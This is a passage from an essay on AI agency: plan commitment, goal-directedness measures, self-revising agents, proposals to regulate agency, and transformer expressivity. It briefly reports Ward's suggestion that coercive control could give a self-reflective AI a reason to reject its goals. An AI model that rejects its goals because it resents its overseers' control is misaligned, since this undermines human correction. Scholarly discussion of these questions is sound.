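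A system that writes a new plan at every step always has a text labelled "plan", but that text doesn't rule out any options, because the system is about to replace it. Even if each new plan matches the last, the system is reaching the same conclusion again rather than relying on an earlier decision. On this view, it is therefore less of a planning agent than a system that can hold to its plan. The stability Bratman has in mind must be reasonable, however, so he isn't recommending stubbornness. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, adds a separate norm of plasticity, mainly for plans that agents abandon without reconsidering them.

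Computer scientists adopted these ideas early, in belief-desire-intention systems, and have begun to apply them to language models. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses Bratman to argue that a system doesn't become more agentic just by being able to perform more actions. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) treats a queue of tool calls or a workflow as the system's intention. The scaffold carries it out step by step unless something triggers reconsideration, such as new evidence or too much risk. In such a design, much of the commitment comes from the scaffold, and the model on its own might have abandoned the plan partway through.

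The conference abstract *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) challenges Bratman by drawing on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its choices. It defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. An agent that plans this way chooses its ends and means together, so its intention doesn't come first and end deliberation, as Bratman claims it does. Some agents may well reach decisions like this, but the account leaves open what happens between deciding and acting, when the stability of a plan matters.

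### One task under three policies

Suppose a delivery robot has 18 minutes to earn points in a long corridor. Each step and each round of deliberation takes a minute. At the start, it can make a delivery worth 6 points, ten steps east. At the end of minute 7, a delivery worth 20 points becomes available, two steps west of the starting point.

The robot could deliberate before every step, or only once it has completed its current delivery. It could also reconsider selectively. A rule that Cariani takes from Pollack and Ringuette's early experiments reopens deliberation only if

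$$\text{points for the new goal} - \text{points for the current goal} > v$$

where $v$ is a threshold that the designer chooses. With $v = 10$, the new delivery passes because $20 - 6 = 14$, whereas one worth 12 points would not.

| When the robot reconsiders | What happens | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Before every step | It is only four steps east when it considers the new delivery, and it can no longer reach either destination before minute 20 | 0 |
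| Never during a delivery | It makes the first delivery in minute 11, then is too far away to make the second | 6 |
| Only for a much better option | It turns back after six steps and makes the second delivery in minute 16 | 20 |

The result depends on the numbers. Without the second delivery, the stubborn robot would do as well as the selective one. If deliberation took no time, the robot that deliberates before every step would also earn 20 points. Cariani reports simulations by Kinny and Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered did best in an environment that changed slowly, while agents that reconsidered constantly did best in one that changed very quickly.

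*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in a language model. Llama-3.3-70B was run 100 times in each of two text-based environments, a maze-like search and a survival game called Crafter. It was told to plan at every step, every two, four, eight or more steps, or never. In both environments, it did best at intermediate intervals. In the search task, the version that planned at every step also retraced its own path most often.

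The robot in the corridor fails because thinking takes time, but these environments pause while the model plans. Paglieri and colleagues propose that frequent replanning also has a cost in instability:

$$C_{\text{noise}} = k_{\text{noise}} \cdot f_p \cdot (1 - \bar{Q}_p)$$

Here $f_p$ is how often the agent replans, $\bar{Q}_p$ is the average quality of its plans, and $k_{\text{noise}}$ sets the size of the effect. Frequent replanning does the most harm when the plans are poor. The researchers didn't measure this harm directly, and suggest that longer inputs may also have distracted the model.

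When told to plan only when necessary, the model tended to plan either always or never. The researchers then trained a much smaller model, first on examples of occasional planning and then by reinforcement learning. The smaller model scored slightly higher than the larger one, 0.387 to 0.379, and produced 85% less text. It could also follow plans written by people, and with their help it collected diamonds in Crafter, which it never managed alone. This suggests that a plan the system sticks to can help people steer it. But the model's commitment to its own plans was modest, since it completed only 20% of them.

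An agent's success rate doesn't show how committed it is to its plans. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of agent in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*. One kind planned all the way to the goal by guessing what it hadn't seen, while the other planned only from what it had observed. Both had similar success rates across three language models. The agents with long plans made more failed attempts, but they needed about 40% fewer model calls when they had accurate statistics about the layout.

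These results also suggest an objection to Bratman. If commitment is valuable because deliberation uses limited resources, an AI system with enough computing power might not need it. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari 2026) derives a version of this from a mathematical model in which, if replanning uses no resources, the only reason to keep a plan is that others depend on it. Cariani agrees that a separate mechanism for reconsideration would be pointless if deliberation used no resources, but doubts that this condition holds for open-ended problems such as creative work or choosing when to change the subject of a conversation. If Cariani is right, stable plans will remain useful to AI systems for some time. But their usefulness when resources are limited doesn't obviously make them a requirement for agency, and Bratman's argument supports the claim that they are useful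 better than the claim that agency requires them.

### What philosophers require of AI systems

Patrick Butlin requires less for agency than Frankfurt or Bratman do. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but that systems trained by supervised learning, which learn from examples labelled with the correct answers, are not. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of an output, meaning what it leads to later. On this account, a spam filter that retrains itself on its user's corrections isn't an agent, however often it changes.

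Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further and argues that some of these systems act for reasons. They search ahead using a model of the environment, so they represent the likely results of their actions and how valuable those results are. He concludes that they act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Acting for reasons in this sense requires foresight, but not evaluating one's goals or sticking to a plan.

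Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that Butlin has described only an advanced form of goal-directedness. For Dung, agency has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning and intentionality. A system can score high on one and low on another. Intentionality means acting for reasons, and Dung proposes that a system does this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or revise them as a result. The proposal doesn't require consciousness. It is close to Frankfurt's view, although Dung leaves open whether a system could act for reasons in some simpler way.

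In Dung's scheme, self-revision contributes mainly to autonomy. A highly autonomous system learns about the world and can develop goals that its designer didn't give it. An OpenClaw agent that writes its own skills gains some autonomy, but it gains intentionality only if the change results from reflecting on its reasons. Dung's planning dimension differs from Bratman's account because it measures how far ahead a system can plan and hardly covers whether the system keeps to the plan.

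Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, applies Frankfurt more directly. One of Ward's conditions for personhood is self-reflection, the ability to evaluate oneself and change oneself as a result. Ward knew of no attempt to test AI systems for this, although researchers have since asked models to judge revised versions of their own prompts. Ward was also unsure whether reasoning within a conversation would be enough or whether the system would have to keep learning. Ward thinks a self-reflective system could be much harder to control, and that overly coercive control could give it a reason to reject its current goals.

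Other philosophers disagree about whether any of this is necessary. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly because they operate within pre-programmed objectives. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, holds that even free will requires only that a system be an intentional agent, have alternatives to choose from, and have beliefs and desires that make the difference to what it does. These conditions don't mention second-order volitions, so a wanton could satisfy them.

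### Which standard judges a revision

Frankfurt's and Bratman's accounts together suggest a test for self-revising systems. The test is to find out what standard determines whether a change to the system goes ahead, where that standard came from, and whether the system can revise it.

| Proposed revision | Standard that judges it | Where the standard came from | Can the system revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
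| New code in a hyperagent | Score on a set of tasks | The researchers | No |
| A new skill after an OpenClaw review | The review instruction, as the model interprets it | OpenClaw's developers and the model's training | Not during the review |
| An OpenClaw agent's edit to SOUL.md | The agent's current files, as the model interprets them | Developers, the user, the agent's earlier edits and the model's training | The files, but not the weights |

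The hyperagent does worst on this test, although it can change more of its own program than an OpenClaw agent normally does. The edit to SOUL.md does best, because the standard can include something the agent wrote earlier.

Philosophers disagree about how much the origin of a standard matters. Frankfurt held that people can identify with a desire however they came to have it. But suppose a hypnotist implants a desire in someone, together with a second-order volition in favour of it. The person would endorse the desire, but it would still seem odd to call it their own. AI developers may resemble the hypnotist, since training can give a model both a tendency and a disposition to approve of it. A model's approval of its own values is therefore weak evidence that they belong to it. But people get many of their values from their upbringing, and List points out that nobody controls everything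 that formed their character. It seems too strict to require that a standard come from the system itself. A more reasonable requirement is that the system could reject the standard after reflecting on it.

Whether the standard can change therefore matters, but an agent doesn't need to be able to revise everything. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) argued that the authority of practical reason derives from love, which he regarded as a matter of the will. People can't just decide what to love, so a standard may be fixed and still be someone's own. The hyperagent's score is different because people outside the system set it and could replace it at any time.

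A system that could revise all of its standards would face the opposite problem. It might approve each small change to SOUL.md by the standards it held at the time, and still end up with a version that it would have rejected at the start. No commitment would have lasted through the whole process. Theorists have formally studied when a rational agent would preserve its goals, but for Bratman the more basic point is that an agent needs some commitments that it doesn't reconsider at every opportunity.

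## The view that pursuing goals is enough for agency

A chess program can beat almost anyone without changing its own code, remembering past games or reflecting on whether winning is worthwhile. Its opponent still has to work out what it is trying to do, as they would against a human. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that pursuing goals is enough for agency. On this view, an agent doesn't need to be able to change its own rules, which Floridi and Sanders's adaptability criterion requires, or to endorse its own desires, which Frankfurt required of persons.

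If this view is right, a system does not have to revise itself to be an agent, and revising itself is not enough to make it one.

### Predicting a system from its goals

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Someone who takes the physical stance traces the electrical signals through its circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Someone who takes the design stance follows the program's instructions and assumes it works as intended. Dennett thought the best chess programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes the computer has certain information and certain goals, such as checkmate, and works out the most rational move. On the view that grew out of this idea, an agent is a system whose behaviour people can best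 predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

In 1971, Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer worked, not that it really had them. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) went further and argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. This seems to count too many things as believers. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put, so ascribing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power.

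Another worry is that agency would then depend on the observer's ignorance. Martians with a perfect grasp of physics could predict human behaviour from the movements of particles, without ascribing beliefs to anyone. Dennett thinks they would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with many different finger movements and tones of voice, with the same effect on the market. It is an objective fact whether the intentional stance works, even though people can choose whether to adopt it.

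Dennett does expect more sophisticated agents to change in some ways. A simple thermostat could be switched from controlling the temperature of a room to controlling the water level in a tank, and it would work just as well. A system with many ways of sensing and acting is harder to repurpose because it detects that its surroundings are different and changes its internal state. But this needn't involve self-revision in any interesting sense. A chess program, for example, updates its record of the board after every move but follows the same rules throughout.

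### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. This excludes systems that look goal-directed only by accident. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit does count as an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

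Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise. Three variables describe a single round: the mouse's choice $D$, its final position $X$, and its utility $U$, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The choice affects the position, which affects the utility.

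If the mouse goes right, it can get the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

If the mouse goes left, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.30, so it should go right. But a clockwork mouse that always went right would do just as well, and the three variables don't distinguish it from a mouse that wants cheese.

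Kenton and colleagues give each original variable a mechanism variable, which describes how the original variable gets its value. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, $p$, the mechanism for its utility is the usual location of the cheese, $q$, and the mechanism for its choice is its decision rule. An experimenter can then change $p$ or $q$ for many rounds, long enough for the mouse to learn about the change, and see whether its decision rule changes too.

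| $p$ (keeps its footing) | $q$ (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese going right | Chance of cheese going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

A mouse that learns to follow the last column is an agent by this definition, and the clockwork mouse isn't. The experimenter must change the mechanisms and not just the outcome of one round, because a mouse that someone picks up and moves once has no opportunity to adapt.

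The experimenter can also find out what the mouse is pursuing by breaking the links between variables. If the mouse gets cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up, it has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects where it goes, it has no reason to adapt to the location of the cheese, which indicates that it was adapting because of what its choices led to.

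Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the right decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose optimally, even after every change the experimenter makes, which real animals and AI systems often fail to do. The procedure can also miscount agents. When a person and a robot assistant share a goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent.

### When training does the adapting

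This definition relies on adaptation but leaves open what does the adapting, so it doesn't clearly support the view that agents must be able to change their own rules. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent on its own. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent.

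Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Once engineers have trained a system and frozen its policy, it generally keeps following that policy even if its actions start to have different effects. Training it again in the changed environment would produce a different policy. So the frozen policy is usually not an agent by itself, but the system counts as one if you include the training process. They regard this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

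This allows a frozen model to count as an agent, but perhaps too easily. Someone who chose a rock to block a pipe would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and the person together also satisfy the definition, even though the person clearly supplies all the agency. Reinforcement learning is a better case because an automatic process makes the individual changes. But that process may have ended months before anyone uses the system, and it seems odd for a system's present agency to depend on whether an observer counts its past training as part of it.

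A frozen model can also adapt without further training. In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last group, partly because people can teach them things in the prompt. For example, if someone asks a single-pass model for advice on a card game and mentions that tonight the lowest score wins, a good model will recommend different cards than usual. It has adapted to a change in what its recommendations lead to, although its weights stay the same and it keeps nothing afterwards. This is probably the best argument that self-revision isn't necessary for agency, because the model adapts while it is in use.

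### Scoring a policy that never changes

The procedure in *Discovering Agents* only gives a yes or no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a score for how goal-directed a system is. The score measures how much better someone can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal, with some degree of competence, than by assuming it acts at random.

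In their example, the mouse can see which of two sides the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives that direction a probability of 0.8, while a random guess gives it 0.5. The score is the average difference between the logarithms of these two predictions:

$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. The lectern also scores 0, because it has only one option, which leaves nothing to predict. A system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect.

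None of this requires the system to change. The calculation needs only a policy, so a policy that engineers froze years ago can get the maximum score. However, the score measures evidence of trying more than success. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. In a small simulated world, making a goal easier to reach lowered the score of the best policy for that goal, because reaching it was weaker evidence of trying.

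The result also depends on what the researcher measures. Any system without randomness is perfectly goal-directed if its goal is to do exactly what it does, so scoring a language model against the text it writes is of little use. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if one early difference sends them to different parts of their environment.

### A chess program and a self-tuning database

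A fixed chess program searches ahead from the current position, picks the move that leads to the best results, and never revises itself. For Dennett, this is a standard case for the intentional stance. By the causal definition, whether the program is an agent depends on how it works. If a tournament's organisers announce that the first player to lose all their pieces wins, a program with the usual aim built in will go on protecting its pieces until its developers change it. But a program that reads the rules from a file before each game will start giving its pieces away, using the same code. The second program meets the causal definition without revising itself or being changed by its developers.

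The opposite case, a system that revises itself without pursuing goals, shows that self-revision is not sufficient for agency. Imagine a database that measures how much data its answers took up each day and sets aside a proportional amount of memory for the next. This is self-revision, because the database's own outputs change how it works later. But it would do the same if setting aside more memory made it slower. It isn't pursuing speed or any other goal, and it isn't an agent under the causal definition or in ordinary usage.

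A database might try several settings every night, time its answers and keep the fastest setting. It would adapt if the effects of its settings were reversed, so by the causal definition it is an agent whose goal is speed. Most people would still call it software that tunes itself. Supporters of the view have to accept that the database is an agent or require more than adaptation.

Chai and Railton's seven capacities make the result easier to accept, because each system has its own profile of strengths and weaknesses. A sponge larva, for instance, has only the beginnings of a nervous system and cannot plan. But it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to settle on a coral reef. A grain of sand might follow the same path through the water, but only because the current carried it. Chai and Railton regard the larva, like the robot vacuum cleaner, as a simple agent.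 The two pieces of software can be compared in the same way:

| Capacity | Fixed chess program | Database that tests its settings |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The board and the legal moves | Its settings and recent response times |
| Goals | Winning the game | Answering quickly |
| Expectations | How good each future position would be | That the fastest setting will stay fast |
| Decisions | Chooses the best move | Chooses the fastest setting |
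| Planning | Many moves ahead | Almost none |
| Learning | None | From each night's tests |
| Autonomy | Plays without help | Tunes itself without help |

The database can learn and the chess program can plan. Chai and Railton don't try to rank systems with different abilities on a single scale, so they don't have to decide which of the two is more of an agent overall. Many people will feel that the chess program is, probably because it can pursue its goal in many situations its programmers never considered.

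The profile also gives a sensible result when a system stops learning. Chai and Railton discuss AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. If its developers turned off its learning before a match, it would lose one of the seven capacities but would still represent the board, expect results and plan. On this account, it would still be an agent, but a less developed one than it was during training, even though Chai and Railton consider learning central to agency.

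### Goals that change during use

The strict causal definition and the score both work best when a system keeps the same goal long enough for someone to identify it, which a self-revising system may not do. An OpenClaw agent that has edited SOUL.md many times could have different priorities in June than in January, and someone who checks only whether it pursues goals may miss what has changed.

The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* can illustrate the problem. Suppose a mouse always runs towards the cheese for 50 rounds, then always runs away from it for another 50. It gets the maximum score of 0.69 for each half, but a score of 0 for all 100 rounds combined, because it went towards the cheese half the time. The mouse would seem to be choosing at random, even though it had one clear goal and then switched to another.

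Scoring each period separately is a partial solution, but it doesn't explain why the system switched goals. In a footnote to their post, MacDermott and colleagues suggest that preferences about one's own preferences could be modelled by adding mechanism variables for the mechanism variables. A researcher could then ask whether the system would have changed its goals differently if the change had had different effects. Suppose an agent removed flattery from its instructions because its user complained. If it would have added more flattery for a user who enjoyed it, the edit served a further goal of pleasing the user. By this reasoning, the agent pursued one goal throughout and changed only its way of pursuing that goal.

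Some changes may not serve any further goal. The system then has a series of goals and is less coherent. In the post, this means that its separate decisions aim at less similar things. MacDermott and colleagues contrast governments, which can pursue a building project for decades, with early language agents, which quickly wandered off course. They treat coherence as one of several dimensions of agency, so a system whose goals drift could be less of an agent but still be one.

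This is a good reply about agency. A person who gives up law to become a gardener was an agent before and after, and we don't need a special theory of agency to explain that. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) treats adaptation as a requirement, because without it a system couldn't keep up goal-directed behaviour over time. But the paper means adapting to changes in the effects of actions, which a system can do without changing its goals.

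The reply is less helpful to someone who has to rely on the system. The intentional stance gives good predictions only if the observer attributes the right goals to the system, and an observer who infers goals from behaviour will notice a new one only after the system has started to act on it. The extra layer of variables might help predict such changes, but so far it is only a suggestion.

### Measuring and regulating agency directly

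If agency comes in degrees and doesn't depend on consciousness or life, regulators could in principle measure it and set limits. They would first have to separate agency from ability. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) argues that existing scales mostly measure how difficult a system's tasks are or how much freedom people choose to give it. For example, a system at the top of OpenAI's five-level scale, which runs from chatbots to organisations, could still be a tool.

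*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to correct for ability by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities when a task requires it to combine them. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed in this sense. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a model may fail consistently because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. The researchers therefore examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour while it navigated a grid.

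*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* contains the most direct proposal for regulation. To measure preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, researchers would train probes, which are simple statistical tools that read a property from the model's internal activity. They would also find a direction in that activity, $v$, that corresponds to more of the property. To raise or lower it, software would adjust the activity $h$ at chosen layers while the model runs:

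$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The software would adjust $\alpha$ until the probe showed the desired level. The proposal calls these controls "agency sliders". An agent that helps run a power grid could have low preference rigidity and little independence but high goal persistence, so that it is reliable without acting on its own initiative. A research assistant could have more independence.

With such measurements, regulators could require tests before release, much like crash tests for cars, and set different limits for different industries. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. There could also be an absolute limit on agency, above which nobody could develop or deploy a system. This all depends on whether the probes work, which, according to the proposal, still needs to be tested on different kinds of agents and tasks.

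Others would rely on behaviour. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent, that assigns systems to levels of intentionality, each meant as a threshold for managing risk. On the scale for purpose, a purely reactive system is at level 0, one that can restate its goal but is easily redirected is at level 1, and one that sustains self-directed agency across contexts is at level 4. Chai and Railton suggest regulating AI agents somewhat as the law regulates corporations, which can pursue goals and answer for misconduct without having a unified mind.

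Self-revision would make these schemes harder to apply. A probe trained on one set of weights might give misleading readings after the system changes them, and a test before release covers only the version tested. More importantly, a system with a low agency score isn't necessarily easy to control. An agent that adopted a new goal whenever a message suggested one would score low on preference rigidity, goal persistence and purpose. It could stay under an agency limit and still be much harder to predict than a chess program that always tries to win.

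## Whether self-revising systems differ in kind from single-pass models

A short mathematical argument suggests that every self-revising system, even a hyperagent, is one fixed function, just as a single-pass model is, and that the two differ only in how much they take as input. The difference looks like one in kind because a single-pass model asked the same question in January and in June draws its reply from the same probabilities both times, while a self-revising system may not.

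### One function from history to action

The argument starts from Tallam's update rule $M$, which produces the next state from the state $x_t$, the task $u_t$, the feedback $e_t$ and the action $a_t$. The first two updates are

$$x_1 = M(x_0, u_0, e_0, a_0)$$

$$x_2 = M(x_1, u_1, e_1, a_1)$$

Substituting the first line into the second gives

$$x_2 = M(M(x_0, u_0, e_0, a_0), u_1, e_1, a_1)$$

and $x_1$ has disappeared. Repeating this at every step removes all the intermediate states. Only the starting state $x_0$ and the history $h_t$ remain, where $h_t$ is the full record of tasks, feedback and actions before step $t$. If $F$ stands for all the nested updates, then

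$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u_t, F(x_0, h_t))$$

Here $\pi$ doesn't need the subscript it has in Tallam's version, because $x$ contains everything about the system that can change. A single-pass model is a fixed function from a prompt to probabilities over replies, and $\pi$ is also a fixed function, with a longer input. If the owner edits a file or installs a new model, that change is added to the history as another input.

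The argument still applies to a hyperagent, which rewrites part of $M$, because we can count the program's text as part of the state and redefine $M$ as the interpreter that runs that program. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar model. An agent's action includes the name of the policy it will follow next, which could be the text of a computer program, and a fixed interpreter turns each name into a policy. There are more policies than names, so an agent that could rewrite itself freely still couldn't adopt some of them.

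Everitt and colleagues use "policy" to mean a rule that chooses an action for every possible history. By this definition, a Q-learning system follows a single policy even as its behavior changes. Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, keeps a running estimate of how well each action works in each situation and updates it after every attempt. The system may turn left at a junction on Monday and right at the same junction on Friday, but it uses the same rule to choose an action from its whole history on both days.

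Everitt and colleagues treat the Gödel machine differently, since new source code makes it follow a different policy. This contrast depends partly on how a theorist describes the system. In their model, the history records every choice of a new policy, so we could define a larger policy that always does what the most recently chosen policy prescribes. The Gödel machine would follow that larger policy throughout. They have a good reason not to describe it this way, because they want to know when a rational agent would choose to replace its policy, and the larger policy would hide that choice.

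The argument is sound, but it applies to almost everything. If people obey the laws of physics, a person's behaviour today is a fixed function of their state at birth and everything that has happened to them since, perhaps with some randomness. Few people conclude from this that people never change or aren't agents. The argument only shows that any system described as changing its rule can also be described as applying a fixed rule to a growing input.

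### A refund limit written in two ways

Suppose an online shop's system can grant refunds of up to 50 dollars, and raises this limit by 10% after each good review of its service. Customers who get their money back are presumably more likely to leave a good review, so the system's own decisions help to raise the limit. That makes it a simple case of self-revision. If $L_n$ is the limit after $n$ good reviews and $r$ is the refund a customer asks for, the program is

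$$L_0 = 50, \qquad L_{n+1} = 1.1 \times L_n, \qquad \text{grant if } r \le L_n$$

A second programmer could write the same system as a fixed formula:

$$\text{grant if } r \le 50 \times 1.1^n$$

| Good reviews so far | Limit in dollars | Decision on a 120-dollar request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.00 | Refuse |
| 5 | 80.53 | Refuse |
| 9 | 117.90 | Refuse |
| 10 | 129.69 | Grant |

The tenth review changes the first program, but in the second it is just another input to a rule that was there from the start. Nobody could tell from the decisions alone which program the shop was running.

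The formula does need to know $n$, however, so something has to keep count. The self-revising program stores one number and can forget the reviews. A program that runs the formula and keeps nothing between requests has to receive the record of reviews every time. Writing the system as a fixed function therefore moves its memory into its input. This hardly matters with ten reviews, but for an OpenClaw agent that has been running for a year, the input would include everything that had happened to it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that real language models can only read text up to a large but fixed length, for example 256,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The single-pass version of the year-old agent exists as a mathematical function, but its input may well be too long for the model to read.

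### What a model can compute with more steps

A system that builds on its own earlier results may be able to solve problems that one without this ability cannot. Theorists have fairly exact results on this for transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models.

A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, so a longer prompt adds parallel work but no further steps in sequence. This is a problem for tasks in which each step depends on the one before. For example, a ball might be under the first of five cups while someone swaps the cups two at a time. If they swap cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 5, the ball moves to position 3, then 5, then 2. Following a thousand swaps one at a time takes a thousand steps. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on,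 reduces this to about ten rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked what changes if the model can write intermediate tokens before it answers. Let $f$ be the function that reads a text and gives the next token. Then

$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x) \cdot f(f^k(x))$$

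where the dot means joining two pieces of text. At each step, the model reads everything so far, including what it has written itself, and adds one token. In the cup game, it can write the ball's position after each swap, so the next token depends only on the last position and the next swap.

How much intermediate tokens help depends on how their number grows with the input length $n$. The smallest class in the table, TC⁰, contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of $n$. Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote.

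| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Still at most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About $n$ | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the cup game |
| A power of $n$, such as $n^2$ | With all such powers together, exactly P, the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |
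| No limit | Anything a computer program can do |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved most of the results for longer chains. Kolaitis and Sengupta, who survey the field, credit Chiang (2025) with proving that the TC⁰ limit applies to transformers with softmax attention, the kind that practical models use. Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved that these transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if there is no limit on how many tokens they can write.

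The way these simulations work is relevant to the fixed-function argument. A Turing machine overwrites symbols on a tape, but a transformer can only add to its text, so it writes a token for each of the machine's steps, recording which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote then. For example, if the machine writes A, moves right, writes B and moves left, the moves add up to zero, so the machine is back at its starting point, where it last wrote A.

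Finding the last visit is the hardest part. The model computes positions as averages, so position 3 appears as 3/10 after ten tokens and as 3/20 after twenty. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by storing the number together with $1/i$, where $i$ is the number of tokens, and rescaling the pair to a standard length. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) then become identical, so the model can match them. A fixed rule applied to a growing record can therefore simulate a machine that constantly changes its own memory.

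These theorems assume that the model's numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text, just enough for it to count positions. With a fixed number of bits, a transformer that answers immediately can't even take a majority vote over a long input. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design. All the results concern what some choice of weights could do as inputs get longer. A trained model may never learn those weights, and Kolaitis and Sengupta consider it a central challenge to connect the theory to the behaviour of real models.

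Merrill and Sabharwal's claim that intermediate tokens add power also depends on unproved conjectures. If TC⁰ contained every problem in P, a model might not need intermediate steps. Most experts don't expect this, but Kolaitis and Sengupta list the question as open. Widely used assumptions in this field can fail. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. Researchers had derived many results from this hypothesis, that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT always takes exponential time in the worst case, but the transformer theorems don't rely on it. A month later, Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, a long-sought result about computing with addition and multiplication alone. According to the blog's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof doesn't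 provide a way to separate traditional classes such as P and NP, so it probably won't help with TC⁰ either.

Even if all the conjectures are true, the extra power doesn't come from self-revision, because the function $f$ is the same at every step. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) attributes it to the larger number of steps in sequence. The paper also describes looped transformers, which run their internal activity through the same layers repeatedly without writing text. They can carry out every deterministic computation a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

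The important computational difference in the theorems is between answering immediately and working through the problem first, not between single-pass and self-revising systems. A single-pass model can answer either way. One run through its layers produces one token, so a single-pass model that reasons before it answers runs through them thousands of times to compute a single reply. It can then discard all of that reasoning.

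Persistent state helps when a task requires more text than the model can read at once. Merrill and Sabharwal mention earlier work in which a transformer with an external memory simulates a Turing machine, and an agent's files can serve the same purpose. But this is a difference of degree, since adding a disk to a computer has a similar effect and we wouldn't say that makes the computer a different kind of thing.

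### Same decisions, different organisation

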